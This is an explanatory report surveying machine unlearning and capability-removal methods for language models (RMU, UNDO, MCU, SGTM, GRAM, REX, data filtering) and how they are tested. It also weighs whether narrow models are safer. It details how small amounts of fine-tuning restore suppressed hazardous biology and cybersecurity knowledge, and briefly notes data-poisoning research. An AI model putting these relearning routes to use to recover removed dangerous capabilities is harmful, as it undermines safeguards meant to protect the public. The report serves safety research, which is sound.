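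Both tests leave the weights as they are, but anyone who downloads an open model can change them. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a very small amount of fine-tuning on unrelated text restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU. Unrelated text can't have taught the model this material, so it must still have been in the weights. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that much of RMU's effect comes from noise that the model adds to the residual stream when it detects hazardous content. Further training would then only have to switch off this noise to restore the abilities.

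### How to check a removal

The easiest check is to measure the model's accuracy on the retain set and the forget set. Accuracy on the forget set should fall to the level of guessing, not to zero. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), a test of a model's inner layers after one common unlearning method was right only about a fifth of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. The model still held the information, because reversing every answer from the test would give the right one about four times out of five.

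The next step is to test adjacent subjects separately, since an average can hide a large local loss. Jin and colleagues found that the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU make up 15 per cent of its questions but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the points lost under their own method. If the average falls by 3 points and 60 per cent of that comes from 15 per cent of the questions, those subjects have lost an average of 12 points, which a hospital would notice.

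The tester then runs a relearning test, fine-tuning the unlearned model and recording how fast the skill returns. The result can't be interpreted without the training budget, which includes the kind and amount of text, the number of training steps and the number of learning rates tried. For the Korean experiment, Lee and colleagues trained for 500 steps on about 8 million tokens of Korean. They repeated this at ten learning rates and, at each point in training, reported the result from the rate that had restored the most Korean. A tester who tries only one learning rate may pick a bad one and wrongly conclude that the skill is gone.

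But any capable network can learn Korean from enough Korean text, so the return of a skill doesn't prove that it was there all along. For comparison, the tester also has to give the same training to a model that never saw the forget data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with models of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They counted how many tokens of biology text each model needed to become as good at biology as an ordinary one. A model treated with RMU needed 13 million. A model trained without the articles classified as biology needed 85 million, and one also trained without medicine, chemistry and earth science needed 92 million.

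Results with different token budgets can't be compared. After 5 million tokens, none of the three models would have fully recovered, and RMU might pass as a success. After 100 million, all three would have recovered, and leaving biology out of the training data would look like a failure. A better comparison is the amount of text each model needed to recover fully, and the RMU model needed only about a seventh as much as the strictly filtered one.

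For a large model, there is usually no twin trained without the forget data to compare it with. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, instead use a test that Deeb and Roger devised in 2024. They divide the facts to be removed into two groups that give as little information as possible about each other, and unlearn both. They then fine-tune the model on 80 per cent of the facts and test it on the other 20 per cent. If a model fine-tuned on the dates of some historical events can then also give the dates of others, it can't have learned those other dates from the fine-tuning. The test detects remaining knowledge of separate facts well, but it would work less well for a skill such as multiplication, where practice on some problems teaches a model to solve others.

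### Imitating a model that never had the skill

Lee and colleagues tested whether the problem would remain if unlearning made a model's outputs match those of a model that never had the skill. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, which they call the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero. No unlearning method that works on outputs could do better than this. They also trained a student with random initial weights to match the oracle in the same way.

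Now all three models gave nearly the same outputs, on Korean as well as English. When the researchers trained them on Korean, the fresh student learned at about the same speed as the oracle, but the formerly bilingual model learned much faster at every learning rate. They got the same result with a 300-million-parameter model that could do arithmetic. In that case, the oracle had learned only addition and subtraction, and the forget set was multiplication and division.

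The two students had the same teacher, the same text and almost the same final behaviour, and differed only in their starting weights. The formerly bilingual model must therefore have kept something in its weights that no longer showed in its outputs. It may have kept only parts that are useful for Korean, such as detectors for common syllables, which were no longer connected to its output, rather than the whole skill, but this makes little difference to someone who wants to bring the skill back.

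Developers have no oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model instead. They suppressed the unwanted skill with gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU, which required labelling less than 0.01 per cent of the original training data. They then used unlabelled text to distil each unlearned model into a fresh student network of the same size. The students relearned the skill much more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the forget data. A student is trained only on its teacher's outputs, so it cannot learn a skill that remains in the teacher's weights but is absent from those outputs.

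How well distillation works depends on the quality of the teacher, which is the model after unlearning. Before unlearning, the arithmetic model got 87 per cent of multiplication and division problems right and 87.5 per cent of addition and subtraction problems. Maximum entropy unlearning reduced accuracy on multiplication and division to 1.3 per cent while keeping addition and subtraction at 80 per cent. With RMU, the figures were 6.8 and 62 per cent. Distilling from the RMU teacher was less successful than distilling from the maximum entropy teacher, but still better than RMU alone.

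### UNDO

Training a fresh student costs about as much as training a model from scratch. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed a compromise called UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs). They first suppress the skill as before. Then they damage a copy of the unlearned model by changing all its weights:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

The method damages a copy of the unlearned model by replacing each weight w with (1 − α)w + αβN, where N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, α sets how much of the old weight to give up, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the weights don't change, and with α = 1 and β = 1 the copy is a fresh network. Most of the experiments used β = 0.1. With α = 0.6, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 would then give 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights. Distilling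 the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged copy then repairs it.

Robustness was measured on a scale where 0 means the skill returns as fast as after unlearning alone, and 1 means it returns only as fast as in a model trained without the forget data. More damage gave more robustness but required more repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with α, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, UNDO made a meaningful difference only from about α = 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining with perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute that retraining needed.

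That saving may be smaller than it looks, because Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, and each distillation step also requires the teacher to process the text. Running a model takes about a third as many operations as training it, so a teacher as large as the student adds about a third to every step. If the steps are otherwise equal, 60 to 80 per cent of the steps takes 80 to 107 per cent of the operations. The saving in labelling is more certain, since retraining requires someone to sort the entire training set.

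The results were weaker on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. UNDO with α = 0.25 and no noise made WMDP knowledge return more slowly in every setting tested, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, because they distilled on only 0.015 per cent as much text as its original training used. They expect a developer with more compute to get better results, but have not shown this.

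UNDO's success fits the idea that unlearning leaves a skill's parts in the weights, since destroying more of the old weights makes the skill harder to recover. It doesn't show whether those parts are spread widely or sit in a few places, because UNDO damages every weight alike. A developer who makes a small model by distilling into a fresh network can unlearn the skill first and remove it lastingly with little extra computation, although Lee and colleagues tested only students as large as their teachers. A model made by pruning the original network may keep whatever unlearning left in the weights.

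### Results from 2026

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation of why skills return so easily. They ran forget text through Llama-3.1-8B and used principal component analysis to sort the directions of its internal activity from the most variable to the least. A few dominant directions, which many different texts share, account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activity along these, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change there, but much less along the minor directions. In their simplified theory, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k after T steps is about

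1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If relearning has reversed 99 per cent of the change along one direction, it has reversed less than 5 per cent along another with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss, so training has to change the model elsewhere. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes the feed-forward blocks' output perpendicular to its original direction. They also used an earlier technique, CIR, which removes dominant directions from the gradient. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B. Relearning means fine-tuning on 80 per cent of the facts and testing on the rest.

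| Method | MMLU | WMDP cybersecurity, unlearned | WMDP cybersecurity, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

The last row shows a large improvement on RMU, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, since MCU without CIR helped only slightly. When the researchers subtracted 32 middling or random directions instead of the 32 dominant ones, the score after relearning rose to about 37, so the choice of directions seems to matter. They did not test whether clever prompts, or storing the weights at lower precision, would bring the knowledge back.

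Older methods still fail on the newest models. Jin and colleagues applied nine unlearning methods to three MoE models, then trained each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data. RMU was among the best of the nine before this training.

| Model and subject | Original | After RMU | After further training | Removal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 | 13% |
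| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 3% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 | 36% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 27.5 | 40.6 | 56% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 35.7 | 51.2 | 33% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 26.8 | 35.7 | 63% |

The researchers had removed life-science material from the instruction data, so the models are very unlikely to have relearned the biology from scratch. Nobody was trying to restore this knowledge. A hospital or software firm that fine-tuned one of these models could therefore undo the removal without knowing it.

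The share of the removal that survives can mislead on its own, because the removal may have been small to begin with. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) kept all of its effect on Qwen3.5's biology score, but it had lowered that score only from 83.2 to 76.4.

Removals made after training seem to last longer than they did in 2024, at least in tests of short relearning on facts in one model family. Xiao and colleagues report smaller rebounds on Gemma and Qwen models too. But the nine methods that Jin and colleagues tested did not include CIR or MCU, and nobody has shown that either method's removals would survive 250 million tokens of further training.

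### Problems that better unlearning would not solve

Even completely removing the forget set might not remove the skill. Barez and colleagues argue that a capability can emerge from combinations of harmless knowledge, so a model might work out a security exploit from basic programming concepts. They therefore consider unlearning more promising for privacy, where the target is a specific person's data, than for controlling capabilities. Hierarchy makes the problem worse for narrow models, because a coding model has to keep the simpler skills that an unwanted skill builds on, and a network that has those learns the composite skill far more easily.

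Much hazardous knowledge also has good uses. A security engineer needs to know how attacks work, and a coding model that has lost all knowledge of vulnerabilities may write vulnerable code. Li and colleagues suggest offering the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users. This works only if the developer keeps control of the original's weights.

Developers also rarely know at the start everything they will want to remove. Barez and colleagues expect them to refine the forget set repeatedly as they discover new routes to a harmful capability, and each round of unlearning starts with a model that the previous round has already damaged. If each round removed 2 per cent of the model's remaining general ability, twenty rounds would remove about a third of the original.

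## Confining a skill to removable parts

Skills tend to return after unlearning because the model has stored them in weights that it also uses for other things. A developer who controls the original training can keep an unwanted skill out of the model, or steer it into parts that are easy to delete. A method from 2026 tries to steer the skill into such parts after the original training is over.

### Filtering the training data

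Data filtering is the simplest option. A classifier marks the documents about the unwanted subject, and the developer trains the model on the rest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, among others, filter some of their training data. The best-known evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Shilov and colleagues report that it found filtering withstands fine-tuning attacks better than later unlearning does. In their own Wikipedia models, too, biology knowledge returned much more slowly after filtering than after RMU.

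Filtering depends on labels, and nobody can check trillions of tokens by hand. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used for hazardous biology caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but it removed over 8 per cent of the training data, and only 44 per cent of the documents it marked were hazardous. A more lenient classifier would spare more harmless documents but miss more hazardous ones. Labels for whole documents also miss scattered passages, such as a paragraph on bacteria in a biography of Louis Pasteur.

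Documents that a filter misses may matter more for larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious documents in the training data. The number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, even though the larger models trained on far more text. If ordinary knowledge behaves the same way, a larger model needs a more accurate filter.

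Filtering also produces one set of skills per training run. A developer who wants to offer virology skills to vaccine researchers but not to the public has to train two models. A filtered model can also still use hazardous information that a user pastes into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues observed this, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of their own method.

### Gradient routing and absorption

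In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed an alternative in *Gradient Routing*. Before training, the developer reserves some parameters for a subject. When an example is labelled with that subject, the procedure blocks part of the gradient so that the example mainly changes the reserved parameters. After training, the developer deletes the reserved parameters.

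This method still requires labels, but missing labels harm it much less. Unlabelled examples of the subject can change any parameter, but much of what the network learns from them also ends up in the reserved part. Cloud and colleagues called this absorption, and their method still worked when only half of the unwanted examples were labelled.

A small calculation shows why absorption is plausible. Suppose two neurons feed one output. In plain gradient descent, each neuron's outgoing weight changes in proportion to the output's error times the neuron's activity. After some training on labelled Spanish text, a reserved neuron might have an activity of 2 on Spanish sentences and an ordinary neuron 0.2. An unlabelled Spanish sentence then changes the reserved neuron's weight ten times as much, even though no mask is applied.

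Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They switched off all masks and measured how much each new story would change the reserved parameters and the rest of the network, relative to the size of the parameters in each group. Spanish stories changed the reserved parameters much more than English stories did, and more than they changed the rest of the network. But the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages, so size can't fully explain why so little Spanish ends up there. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

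### SGTM

Shilov and colleagues' own method, selective gradient masking (SGTM, December 2025), reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer. It treats each piece of training text according to its label. The table shows the rules for a model that should lose its knowledge of biology.

| Training text | Parameters used to compute the output | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
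| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved ones only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |

The rule for biology text keeps biology knowledge out of the rest of the network. The rule for text on other subjects trains the network without its reserved parameters, so that it still works after the developer sets them to zero.

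The 2024 version of gradient routing blocked the gradient as it passed backwards through the neurons, which also altered the updates of parameters that were supposed to learn. It also let some unwanted text change shared weights. SGTM computes the whole gradient normally, then discards the part for the protected parameters. The difference was large on Wikipedia, where the older version's final losses were about equal to those a filtered model reached after only a fifth of its training.

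To measure how much unlabelled text gets past the masks, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on the English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, without labels. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. About 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had therefore leaked into the rest of the network. With filtering, the figure is 100 per cent by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

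Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny, and two languages are much easier to tell apart than vaccine research and weapons research.

In a harder test on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of their 254-million-parameter model for biology. An automatic classifier supplied the labels, some of which were wrong. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject. This was the same number as with the strict filter, which also removed neighbouring sciences, and slightly more than the 85 million with the filter that removed only biology.

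SGTM's small lead over the weaker filter may come from its model being slightly worse at everything, which could also slow relearning, rather than from better removal. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model that they had stopped early to match its loss on other subjects, the difference disappeared in the later stages of fine-tuning. The comparison with RMU is much more convincing, because 13 million tokens were enough for the RMU model to relearn what had been removed.

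The researchers converted each method's loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 5 per cent means that an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 5 per cent less compute, and a negative penalty means that it would have needed more.

| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry, earth science | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for biology only | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% |
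| SGTM | 5% | 38% | 99% |

(Shilov and colleagues also give SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 6 per cent.)

The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because they were trained with the same compute on less varied text. SGTM's penalty on general knowledge is therefore closer to 14 per cent when measured against the biology-only filter. SGTM raised the biology penalty from 95 to 99 per cent, but it also lost much more knowledge of medicine and chemistry. On these figures, many developers would choose the simple filter. Shilov and colleagues concede that filtering looks practical in this experiment, but argue that a frontier model could learn a lot from the few documents that escape a filter. They couldn't test this because their models were too small to give meaningful scores on tests such as WMDP.

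### GRAM and the compute ratio

SGTM divides a model's knowledge into a part to keep and a part that can go. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several skills. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small feed-forward block to every layer for each skill. These blocks are the modules. The ordinary feed-forward block, the core, is always active, and the output of the layer is

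h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

Here E₁ is the core, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. GRAM has no router, and the label of the training text determines which module is on.

For a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module compute the output together. The batch always updates the module but only sometimes updates the core and the other shared parameters. A batch of general text always updates the core. Sometimes a randomly chosen module is also active for that batch, which trains the core to work both with and without modules.

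The most important setting is how often the core learns from specialised text. When Roland and colleagues raised it from never to always in a test on children's stories, the model got better at the topics it was supposed to keep, but also at those it was supposed to lose. They chose 30 per cent of batches for the stories and 50 per cent for realistic data, so even GRAM's core learns directly from a good deal of virology.

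They report results as a compute ratio. Let s(ℓ) be the number of training steps that an ordinary model, trained on all the data, needs to reach a loss of ℓ on some subject. Then

compute ratio = s(loss of the tested model) / s(final loss of the ordinary model)

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps, and a model with its virology module removed has the same virology loss as the ordinary model had at step 60,000. Its compute ratio for virology is then 0.6. The ratio should be near 1 for a skill that was kept and low for one that was removed. Small differences in loss can produce large differences in the ratio. For example, if the ordinary model's loss after s steps is proportional to 1/s^0.1, a loss 5 per cent above its final value gives a ratio of (1/1.05)^10, or about 0.61.

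The experiment with children's stories used a 26-million-parameter model and gave four of the 48 story topics a module each. The next table gives compute ratios for the core alone and for the core with each of the four modules, averaged over five sets of topics. "Adapters" is a rival method in which the developer trains a model on general text, freezes it, and then trains a small set of extra weights for each skill.

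| Method | Other stories | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after brief relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM (one model) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters (one model) | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Maximum entropy unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM did almost as well as filtering with one training run instead of five. The ratios of 0.77 and 0.78 for removed topics look high because a model can predict much of a story without having trained on its topic. The filtered models had never seen a story about aliens but could still predict most of the words in one, since aliens in children's stories do ordinary things such as opening doors and making friends. Roland and colleagues also asked the models to continue a story in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring outside his home. GRAM wrote that the boy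 found a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

In a more realistic test, they trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM's performance was again close to that of filtering, on both the kept and the removed skills, using a fifth of the training compute.

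The adapters did too, and they are simpler to add to an existing training procedure. But GRAM's modules worked as well together as separately, whereas the adapters generally got worse when more than one was on. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, where half the training text had no labels, GRAM kept the ratio for removed skills down to 0.60, while filtering and adapters both reached 0.85 because they had to treat all unlabelled text as general. Absorption probably explains GRAM's result, but Roland and colleagues did not test this directly.

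They also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The ratio for removed skills fell as models grew, with both filtering and GRAM. They suggest that a small model's progress on virology comes mostly from learning ordinary English, which the general text also teaches. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its progress depends on the virology papers.

The results at the largest sizes are less certain. The researchers did only one run each at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and at 5 billion they changed how GRAM combined gradients from different batches, which made it look better than expected on the kept skill. The relearning test was also mild. It used about half a million tokens from each removed subject at every model size. That was less relative to the larger models' training, which may explain some of their apparent resistance to relearning.

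### REX: moving a skill after training

SGTM and GRAM both have to be in place when the original training begins, so they can't be used on a finished model. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues published REX (relocating into removable experts), a method for finished mixture-of-experts models.

1. They count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In each layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest difference between the two. An expert picked for 60 per cent of hazardous tokens and 58 per cent of general ones is just popular, while one picked for 20 and 4 per cent seems to have something to do with the subject. They then shrink the weights of the eight originals to between 30 and 70 per cent of their size, which weakens the knowledge there without wrecking the model.
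2. They continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the copies, and general text can change only the original experts. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and to keep general tokens away from them.
3. They delete the copies and apply a light version of RMU to the remaining experts, to suppress what is left.
4. Before release, they put the copies back, fine-tune the complete model in the ordinary way, and delete the copies again.

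The third step makes the main result hard to interpret, because RMU alone can produce a low score. Jin and colleagues therefore tested the steps separately. These are the results for biology on Qwen3.5, with the same fine-tuning as in their test of older unlearning methods.

| Version of the model | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| Copies deleted, no RMU | 62.9 | 78.6 |
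| RMU only | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| RMU only, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 82.0 |
| Copies deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 79.4 |
| The full procedure, with the copies back in place during fine-tuning | 42.8 | 78.7 |

Before fine-tuning, RMU accounts for most of the low score. Deleting the copies alone lowered the score by about 20 points, while RMU alone lowered it by about 42. After fine-tuning, RMU alone had almost no effect. The version that combined RMU with deletion rose to 63.0, almost exactly the score that deletion alone had produced. Fine-tuning therefore restored the knowledge that RMU had suppressed, but not the knowledge removed with the copies.

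The pattern was the same for biology on Intern-S2 (64.3 with deletion alone, 64.6 after fine-tuning). On Gemma 4, and for cybersecurity on all three models, part of RMU's effect also survived.

Jin and colleagues emphasise that their full procedure rises only from 32.4 to 42.8 during fine-tuning, while RMU, the strongest usable rival on this test before fine-tuning, rises from 44.1 to 78.3. (This RMU run was tuned separately, so it differs slightly from the one in the table.) The smaller rise depends on keeping the copies in place during fine-tuning, so that they can absorb any biology the model regains. Only the developer can do this, because the public model comes without the copies. If a hospital downloaded that model and fine-tuned it, the closest test of what would happen is the version that rose to 63.0. Nobody has yet tried to restore the biology deliberately by training a REX model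 on biology text.

It is also unclear how much knowledge moves. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including biology on Qwen3.5, the copies' weights stayed fixed in the second step. The copies therefore held only the knowledge they had when they were copied, and training then weakened what remained in the originals. Jin and colleagues conclude that the copies store the knowledge, because putting them back into the cleaned model raises its biology score from 32.4 to 80.8. Yet before RMU, deleting the same copies lowered the score only from 81.8 to 62.9. Much of the biology must therefore also be elsewhere in the model, and the copies may restore the score partly by letting biology tokens bypass the experts that RMU damaged.

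Still, the copies hold something specific to biology. When Jin and colleagues deleted them from Intern-S2, the biology score fell from 79.4 to 64.3. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9 on average. The two deletions had about the same effect on MMLU.

### The methods side by side

This table also includes RMU and UNDO, two methods that change a finished model without using removable parts. UNDO damages an unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation.

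| Method | When the developer applies it | Labels needed | Main cost | Largest model in the experiments described here | Relearning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Before training | The whole training set | One training run per set of skills | 5 billion | 85 to 92 million tokens to recover biology |
| SGTM | During original training | Part of the training set | 5 to 6% of compute on general knowledge, 38% on related subjects | 254 million | 92 million tokens to recover biology |
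| GRAM | During original training | Part of the training set, sorted by skill | Slightly larger layers and a more complex training procedure | 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens per subject; similar to filtering |
| RMU | After training | A forget set and a retain set | A short training run | 35 billion | 13 million tokens to recover biology |
| UNDO | After training | Under 0.01% of the training data | 60 to 80% of the steps of retraining | 2 billion | About 8 million tokens of Korean |
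| REX | After training, on MoE models only | A forget set and a general set | About 270 million tokens of training for biology on Qwen3.5, plus RMU | 35 billion | None; 250 million tokens of unrelated text |

Only the figures for filtering, SGTM and RMU are directly comparable, because they come from the same experiment. UNDO's 8 million tokens and GRAM's half a million are how much text the testers used, not how much the models needed to recover. REX has the largest number in the last column, but its test was the weakest because its fine-tuning text contained nothing about the removed biology.

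For a new model, filtering is the natural choice if the labels are good and one version is enough. GRAM is more attractive if many labels are missing or different customers need different skills. For a finished model, REX may be worth trying on top of unlearning, but the only evidence for it is one paper by the team that invented it.

### Different skills for different users

With removable parts, a developer can offer several versions of one model. GRAM's four modules can be on or off in any combination, so one training run gives 16 sets of skills, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. A module can also be partly on. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised a module's weight from 0 to 1, the model's ability in the module's subject rose smoothly and its general ability stayed the same.

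Confining a skill to removable parts may make the complete model worse at that skill than an ordinary model. Before anything was deleted, Shilov and colleagues' SGTM model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85 per cent less compute, because biology text could change only a few neurons and one attention head per layer. When this text could also change some shared weights, the complete model was much better at biology, and deletion still removed most of that ability. A vaccine researcher, who needs a model that is good at biology, would want this looser setting.

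Neither version is a narrow model. Switching off GRAM's virology module leaves a model that can still discuss the Roman Republic and suggest a recipe, and that takes almost as much compute to run. At the 800-million-parameter scale, all four modules together have about 197 million parameters, and removing them doesn't shrink the core. To get a narrow coding model this way, a developer would have to make coding a module and put most other subjects in modules too, leaving a small core.

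### What the skills share

A small core might not work, because skills share prerequisites. Roland and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design in which each subject has its own block and there is no large, always-active shared core. It reached a compute ratio of only 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep. Each block had to learn basic English separately from its own small share of the stories, which is less efficient than learning it in a shared core.

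This limits what deletion can achieve. If a parity network stored the four simple parities in its core and the step that combines them in a module, deleting the module would leave the simple parities in place, and they make the composite task easier to learn. Similarly, a language model without its virology module keeps its general knowledge of biology and chemistry and its ability to read scientific papers, all of which would help it relearn virology.

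The Wikipedia experiment gives an idea of how much such prerequisites help. The ordinary model had trained on about 137 million tokens of biology text, which was 3.7 per cent of the 3.7 billion total. The filtered model caught up with it after 85 million tokens of biology text. It already knew English, some chemistry and whatever biology the labels had missed.

A developer can remove some prerequisites too, but then other skills get worse. REX lowered Qwen3.5's average score on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU from 86.9 to 66.9, although the target was only hazardous biology. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with useful ones, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

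All these methods also require the developer to name the skills in advance. With SGTM and GRAM, the developer must do this before the most expensive part of development. If a model turns out two years later to be good at designing a new kind of weapon, it will have no module for that skill, and GRAM would need a new training run. EMO's groups of experts form without subject labels, but nobody can choose the boundaries between them.

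Adding many modules as a precaution makes removal slightly less effective. When Roland and colleagues raised the number of story topics with their own modules from four to 20, the compute ratio for removed topics rose from about 0.65 to 0.74, while general performance stayed the same. Each topic had a smaller share of a fixed amount of text, so its module had less to learn from. Developers can wait to use REX until a danger is known, but it also needs enough text about the subject. REX used about 7 million tokens of hazardous text for cybersecurity, compared with about 160 million for biology. On Gemma 4, deleting the copies without RMU lowered the cybersecurity score by only 1.5 points.

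## Whether a specialised model is safer

Michaud and colleagues give three reasons why narrow models might be safer than general ones. Narrow models may have fewer dangerous skills, be easier to understand and verify, and lack the breadth needed to act on their own in the world. Each reason faces a good objection, and the strength of that objection often depends on how the developer made the model.

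### Fewer dangerous skills

The simplest argument for narrow models is that if a model has never learned chemistry, no prompt will get instructions for a nerve agent out of it. The argument holds in many fields, including weather forecasting, where nobody could use a model like GraphCast to plan a poisoning.

A specialised model can still be dangerous in its own field. Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences and propose new ones. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, describes how researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of these models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete virus genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that killed the bacterium E. coli. Viruses of this kind infect only bacteria, but the article warns that a fairly small model trained on detailed biological data could also design toxins.

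These specialised models can be far smaller than a general assistant. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists seven open biology models with between 6 million and 40 billion parameters, and a rule that applied only to the largest AI systems would miss most of them. Specialised models also lack the understanding needed to recognise a harmful request and refuse it. A general assistant can refuse when a user describes a plan to hurt people, but a protein model receives one string of letters and returns another.

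Developers can leave the most dangerous sequences out of the training data. The Arc Institute did this with Evo 2, excluding viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The exclusion worked on the released model, which performed close to chance on tests with proteins from human viruses. Other researchers later partly restored the ability by training the model further on such viruses. What Evo 2 had already learned about related material presumably helped, as with filtered language models.

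Specialising a model can also make it more dangerous than the general one it came from. In 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber from its general model GPT-6 Astra by training it to find software vulnerabilities, test how attackers could exploit them and help to fix them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), researchers used the model to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. OpenAI reports that Cyber beat Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even counting only those that Astra had not refused. The work was defensive, and Mozilla has fixed many of the Firefox flaws that the model found. Still, OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework.

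### Easier to understand and verify

Verifying a system means proving mathematically that it meets a stated requirement. Testing can't do this, because there are always inputs that nobody tried. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, proposed that people should run powerful AI only if it comes with a proof that a simple program can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, set out a related plan. This plan requires a mathematical model of the world the system acts on, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will keep to them. Neither plan is only for narrow models, but both look more practical for small systems with limited tasks.

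The classic success in verifying neural networks involved very small ones. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of ACAS Xu, an experimental system of 45 networks that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. One kind of requirement is that the network must not advise the drone to carry on as it is when another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

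Each of these neurons passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so it is either on or off. 300 such neurons have up to 2^300 combinations of on and off, about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues' program could handle this because it ruled out huge numbers of combinations at once, but the work still grows steeply with the size of the network. Even the small Llama-3.2-1B has about 131,000 feed-forward neurons. Later programs can handle image classifiers much larger than the ACAS Xu networks, but they usually prove only that small changes to a particular picture won't change the answer.

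The main difficulty in verifying a network may be stating the requirement, rather than the network's size. Engineers can define a safe turn by distance, speed and angle, but nobody knows how to specify which texts would help someone build a weapon. A narrow task can therefore make verification easier, even if the network stays the same size, because the requirement is easier to state. This helps with collision avoidance and perhaps with controlling a chemical plant. It helps much less with a narrow medical model that talks to patients, because safe answers are as hard to specify there as in any other conversation.

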